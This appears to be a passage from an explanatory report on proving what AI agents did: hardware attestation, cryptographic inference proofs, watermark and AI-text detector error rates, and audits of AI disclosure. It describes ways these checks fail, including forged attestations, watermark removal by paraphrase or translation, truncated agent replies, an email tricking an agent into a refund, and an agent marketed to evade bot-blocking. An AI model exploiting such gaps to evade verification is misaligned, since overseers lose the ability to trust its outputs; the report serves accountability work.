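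A signature also doesn't prove that an AI did the work. As with commits, an employee who gets into the agent's account can act under its name, for example to send a friend a refund and have it blamed on the agent.

Similarly, Dana Reyes's fingerprint shows that she approved a request, but not that she understood it. Timing can help, because a court may well doubt that she read 60 requests if the log shows she approved them all in five minutes.

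Technology can't do much about what Reyes understood, but secure hardware and cryptographic proofs can help to establish which model ran.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can set up a trusted execution environment, an area of protected memory that even the server's operating system can't read or alter. Remote attestation lets an outsider check what started there:

1. The hardware computes a hash of the software it loads, called a measurement.
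2. It signs the measurement with an attestation key. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, the manufacturer vouches for this key through a chain of certificates.
3. The outsider follows the chain back to the manufacturer and compares the measurement with the value for the software she expects.

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection must cover them too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the main processor and the GPU each supply a report, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only after the reports pass. According to *πCreds* (2026), this kind of protection slows many language-model workloads only slightly.

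*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a passed check as evidence that the machine *launched* with the approved software. If a malicious email later tricks the agent into paying a refund, the check still passes, because the software hasn't changed. The check also has to cover the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Otherwise a vendor could load a cheaper model into the approved program.

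The more serious weakness is vulnerability to physical attack. *πCreds* reports that attackers have extracted attestation keys by intercepting a computer's memory traffic. It says this completely invalidates the guarantee, since anyone with the key can sign a false report. Manufacturers don't promise protection against physical attacks, but the shop's vendor or its hosting company keeps the machine in its own building, and the vendor is the party whose honesty is in question.

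Attackers haven't always needed physical access. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the ÆPIC Leak, a processor flaw that let ordinary software steal secrets and forge attestations. It adds that nothing in the design stops a manufacturer from helping a spy agency obtain valid attestations for a fake machine. That hardly matters in a dispute over 85 euros, but it could matter for a government's agents.

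### Cryptographic proofs of what a model computed

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip manufacturer. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of model weights. With each reply, it supplies a proof that a model with those weights produces that reply from that prompt.

The checker can verify the proof without running the model again. Most of a model's work is multiplying and adding numbers, so much of the proof is about showing that huge sums have the claimed values. A method called sumcheck reduces a claim about 2ⁿ terms to *n* short rounds, so a sum of about a billion terms takes only 30. In each round the provider has to answer a random challenge, and a false claim would almost certainly fail at least one of them. Producing such proofs takes much more computation than checking them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and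 Wang, 2026) puts the checking time at milliseconds to seconds.

These proofs now take much less time to produce. In November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) cited an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion parameters. That estimate assumed that each token needed a separate proof taking about 13 minutes, but newer systems prove the whole sequence at once. A year later, in *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 US cents. Proofs in this system take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

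The agent called its model twice for the refund, so proving both calls at this price would cost about 13 cents, little compared with 85 euros. Proving a coding session with 500 calls of that length would cost $32 and occupy the GPU for almost 13 hours. Companies could therefore afford proofs for selected actions, such as large payments, much sooner than for everything an agent does.

Sable still has several limits. The proof for that sequence is about 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check. Proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic, so Solberg had to convert the model. The converted model's most likely next token differs from the original's about one time in seven. The proofs also leak information about the weights, and roughly 20,000 of them would expose a closed model. Solberg therefore intends the current system for auditors of open models.

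FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, keeps the weights secret. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times. Solberg, whose own system competes with FlashProve, notes that by default a FlashProve proof checks only one token. The proof also doesn't check the random choices a model makes, and a reply that the provider cut short passes as complete. If that reply came from an agent, the missing last sentence could be an instruction to ask a person first.

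Much faster methods exist, but they rest on less certain assumptions. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to the model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals a small sample for checking. An older full proof for a similar model took 388 seconds. The faster method works only if the sampled values from an honest computation differ enough from those of a substitute.

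Even a perfect proof covers only what the model produced. It could show that model-1 produced the instruction to refund 85 euros from a given prompt, but not that the customer wrote the complaint in that prompt, that the payment service received the instruction or that the shop had allowed the refund. The accountant would still have to check the permission, the log and the bank's records.

### How often watermark tests fail

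An investigator who has only the text of an email, and no log, can test it for a watermark. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) measured how well this works for SynthID-Text, a Google method that Anthropic also uses for its Claude models. Two open models answered 500 questions with and without the watermark. When set to wrongly flag 1% of the unmarked answers, the detector found 39% of the marked answers at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. On code, it did barely better than chance.

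At the minimum length in the EU's Code of Practice, the detector therefore missed about six texts in ten. Its detection rate of 39% corresponds to an average *z* of only about 2, compared with 4.2 at 200 tokens in the first section's example. The version that Nemecek and colleagues tested avoids distorting the model's word choices, which protects quality but weakens the signal. Commercial systems may do better, since Google also distributes a trained detector that the researchers didn't use. Outsiders don't know which settings companies use.

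Nemecek and colleagues review earlier research showing that watermarks mostly survive light editing, but that paraphrasing with a second model weakens them substantially and translation removes them.

A positive result is also easy to misread. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) states that the watermark can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. Claude's translations carry the mark too, because Claude chooses every word. The German version of the employee's safety notice could therefore test positive, although a person wrote the original and the EU Guidelines don't require a mark on the translation.

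### How often AI-text detectors fail

Other detectors look for signs of AI writing in unmarked text and don't need a vendor's key. The best ones now rarely mistake ordinary human writing for AI writing. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports false-alarm rates near zero when leading language models classified 9,687 English documents written by people.

Short, edited and paraphrased texts are harder to classify. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested detectors on short passages and on text that AI had edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero on academic abstracts. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) altered human texts to see whether nine detectors would start flagging them.

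| Text | Share flagged as AI | Test |
|---|---|---|
| AI prose under 100 words | Over 88%, with 0.1% false alarms | *SnapJudge* |
| Human text with minor AI polishing | 1% to 13%, depending on the detector | *SnapJudge* |
| Human abstracts with light AI edits | 38% to 80% | *Why AI Detection Fails* |
| AI text after a tool rewrote it to seem human | Under 4% | *Why AI Detection Fails* |
| Human text after paraphrasing | 0% to 20%, against 1% before | *Attacking Only Half the Data* |

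The two tests of light AI edits used different detectors and different kinds of editing, so their seemingly contradictory rates aren't directly comparable. There is also no agreement on whether a detector should flag lightly edited text. If a person wrote a text and AI polished it, a flag is a false alarm if the question is who wrote it, but correct if the question is whether AI was involved at all. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) recommends evaluating a detector for its intended use, because even Pangram's false-alarm rate is high under some definitions of AI-generated text.

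The definition of "AI-generated" can matter more than the choice of detector. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on admissions essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero labeled few of them "AI". When the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident results, false alarms rose about tenfold. A court should therefore ask which labels and what confidence threshold an accusation relies on.

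Someone can also make a human text look artificial on purpose. *Attacking Only Half the Data* reports that after invisible characters were inserted into human documents, one detector, Binoculars, flagged 62% of them, and another flagged 98%. A colleague with a grudge could insert such characters into an employee's email. An investigator should remove them from a working copy before testing it, and keep the original as evidence.

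### What a flag means among 10,000 emails

As with the classifier for code, even an accurate detector can produce many wrong accusations, and the number depends on how common AI-written texts are. Suppose a company runs a detector on 10,000 emails, and it catches 90% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags 1% of the human-written ones.

| | 20% are AI-written | 2% are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written emails | 2,000 | 200 |
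| AI-written emails flagged | 1,800 | 180 |
| Human emails flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Flags that are right | About 96% | About 65% |

If *s* is the share of AI-written emails, *d* the detection rate and *e* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

*s* × *d* / (*s* × *d* + (1 − *s*) × *e*).

The detector is equally good in both columns. With fewer AI emails to find, its mistakes simply make up more of the flags.

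Paraphrasing human text makes false alarms much more common. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Binoculars flagged 14% of paraphrased human texts. If all the human emails in the 2% case had gone through a paraphrasing tool, and the false-alarm rate rose to 14%, the detector would flag 1,372 of them. Only about 12% of all flags would then be correct, if the investigator still counts paraphrased emails as human.

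The company therefore needs a separate estimate of how many emails are AI-written before it can interpret a flag. If the agent has its own account, the mail server can count the emails sent from it, but not the drafts that employees paste into their own mail. An investigator shouldn't accuse anyone based on one flag, but can use it to decide which logs to examine first.

### What audits have found in practice

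Early audits found that most providers didn't mark or disclose AI output properly. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used AI image generators well before the EU duties began and found adequate watermarking in 38% and adequate deepfake labelling in 8%.

At the end of 2025, 21 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index had no documented default disclosure. Staufer and colleagues add that enterprise platforms generally leave disclosure to the business that deploys the agent. Only seven of the 30 published the stable browser identification and internet addresses that a website needs to recognise them. The makers of one agent, BrowserUse, advertised that it could get past bot-blocking systems and browse "like a human".

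*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, was published in September 2026, the month after the duties began. The researchers collected 10,722 posts on subjects such as elections and public health and had experts examine 500 of them. The platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that the experts identified, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers also uploaded output from ten AI tools with standard marks intact. The platforms labelled 61% of it and commonly stripped the marks afterwards.

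These results don't measure compliance with the AI Act. Article 50 doesn't require platforms to label their users' posts, and it exempts people who post for purely personal reasons. The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent labels as one way very large platforms can reduce risks, but doesn't require them. The transition period for older AI systems was also still running.

Text is harder to audit than pictures. In their September paper, Nemecek and colleagues wrote that nobody outside the companies could test the deployed watermarks. They want vendors to disclose their settings and release matching outputs with and without the mark, and accredited auditors to inspect how vendors manage their keys. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, eligible regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations can now apply to use the company's watermark detector,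 which is still in private preview.

### Why a missing mark doesn't show that a person wrote something

AI-generated text can lack a detectable mark for many reasons. Anthropic lists short length, editing, translation, and the text having been produced by a Claude model before the company added marking to it. Some older Claude models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. A test with one vendor's key can't detect another vendor's text, and someone who runs an open model on her own computer can leave the watermark out.

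Suppose again that 20% of 10,000 emails are AI-written, but now each email has 200 tokens and the AI-written ones carry a single vendor's watermark. At the 39% detection rate that Nemecek and colleagues measured, the detector finds 780 of the 2,000 AI emails and misses 1,220. It finds no mark in 7,920 of the 8,000 human emails. About 13% of the emails without a detected mark are therefore AI-written. If half of the AI emails came from other vendors, that figure would be about 17%, only slightly below the 20% among all emails.

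The Code allows a vendor to add no watermark to emails as short as the shop's 120-token one. If the vendor adds none, finding no mark doesn't change the 20% estimate.
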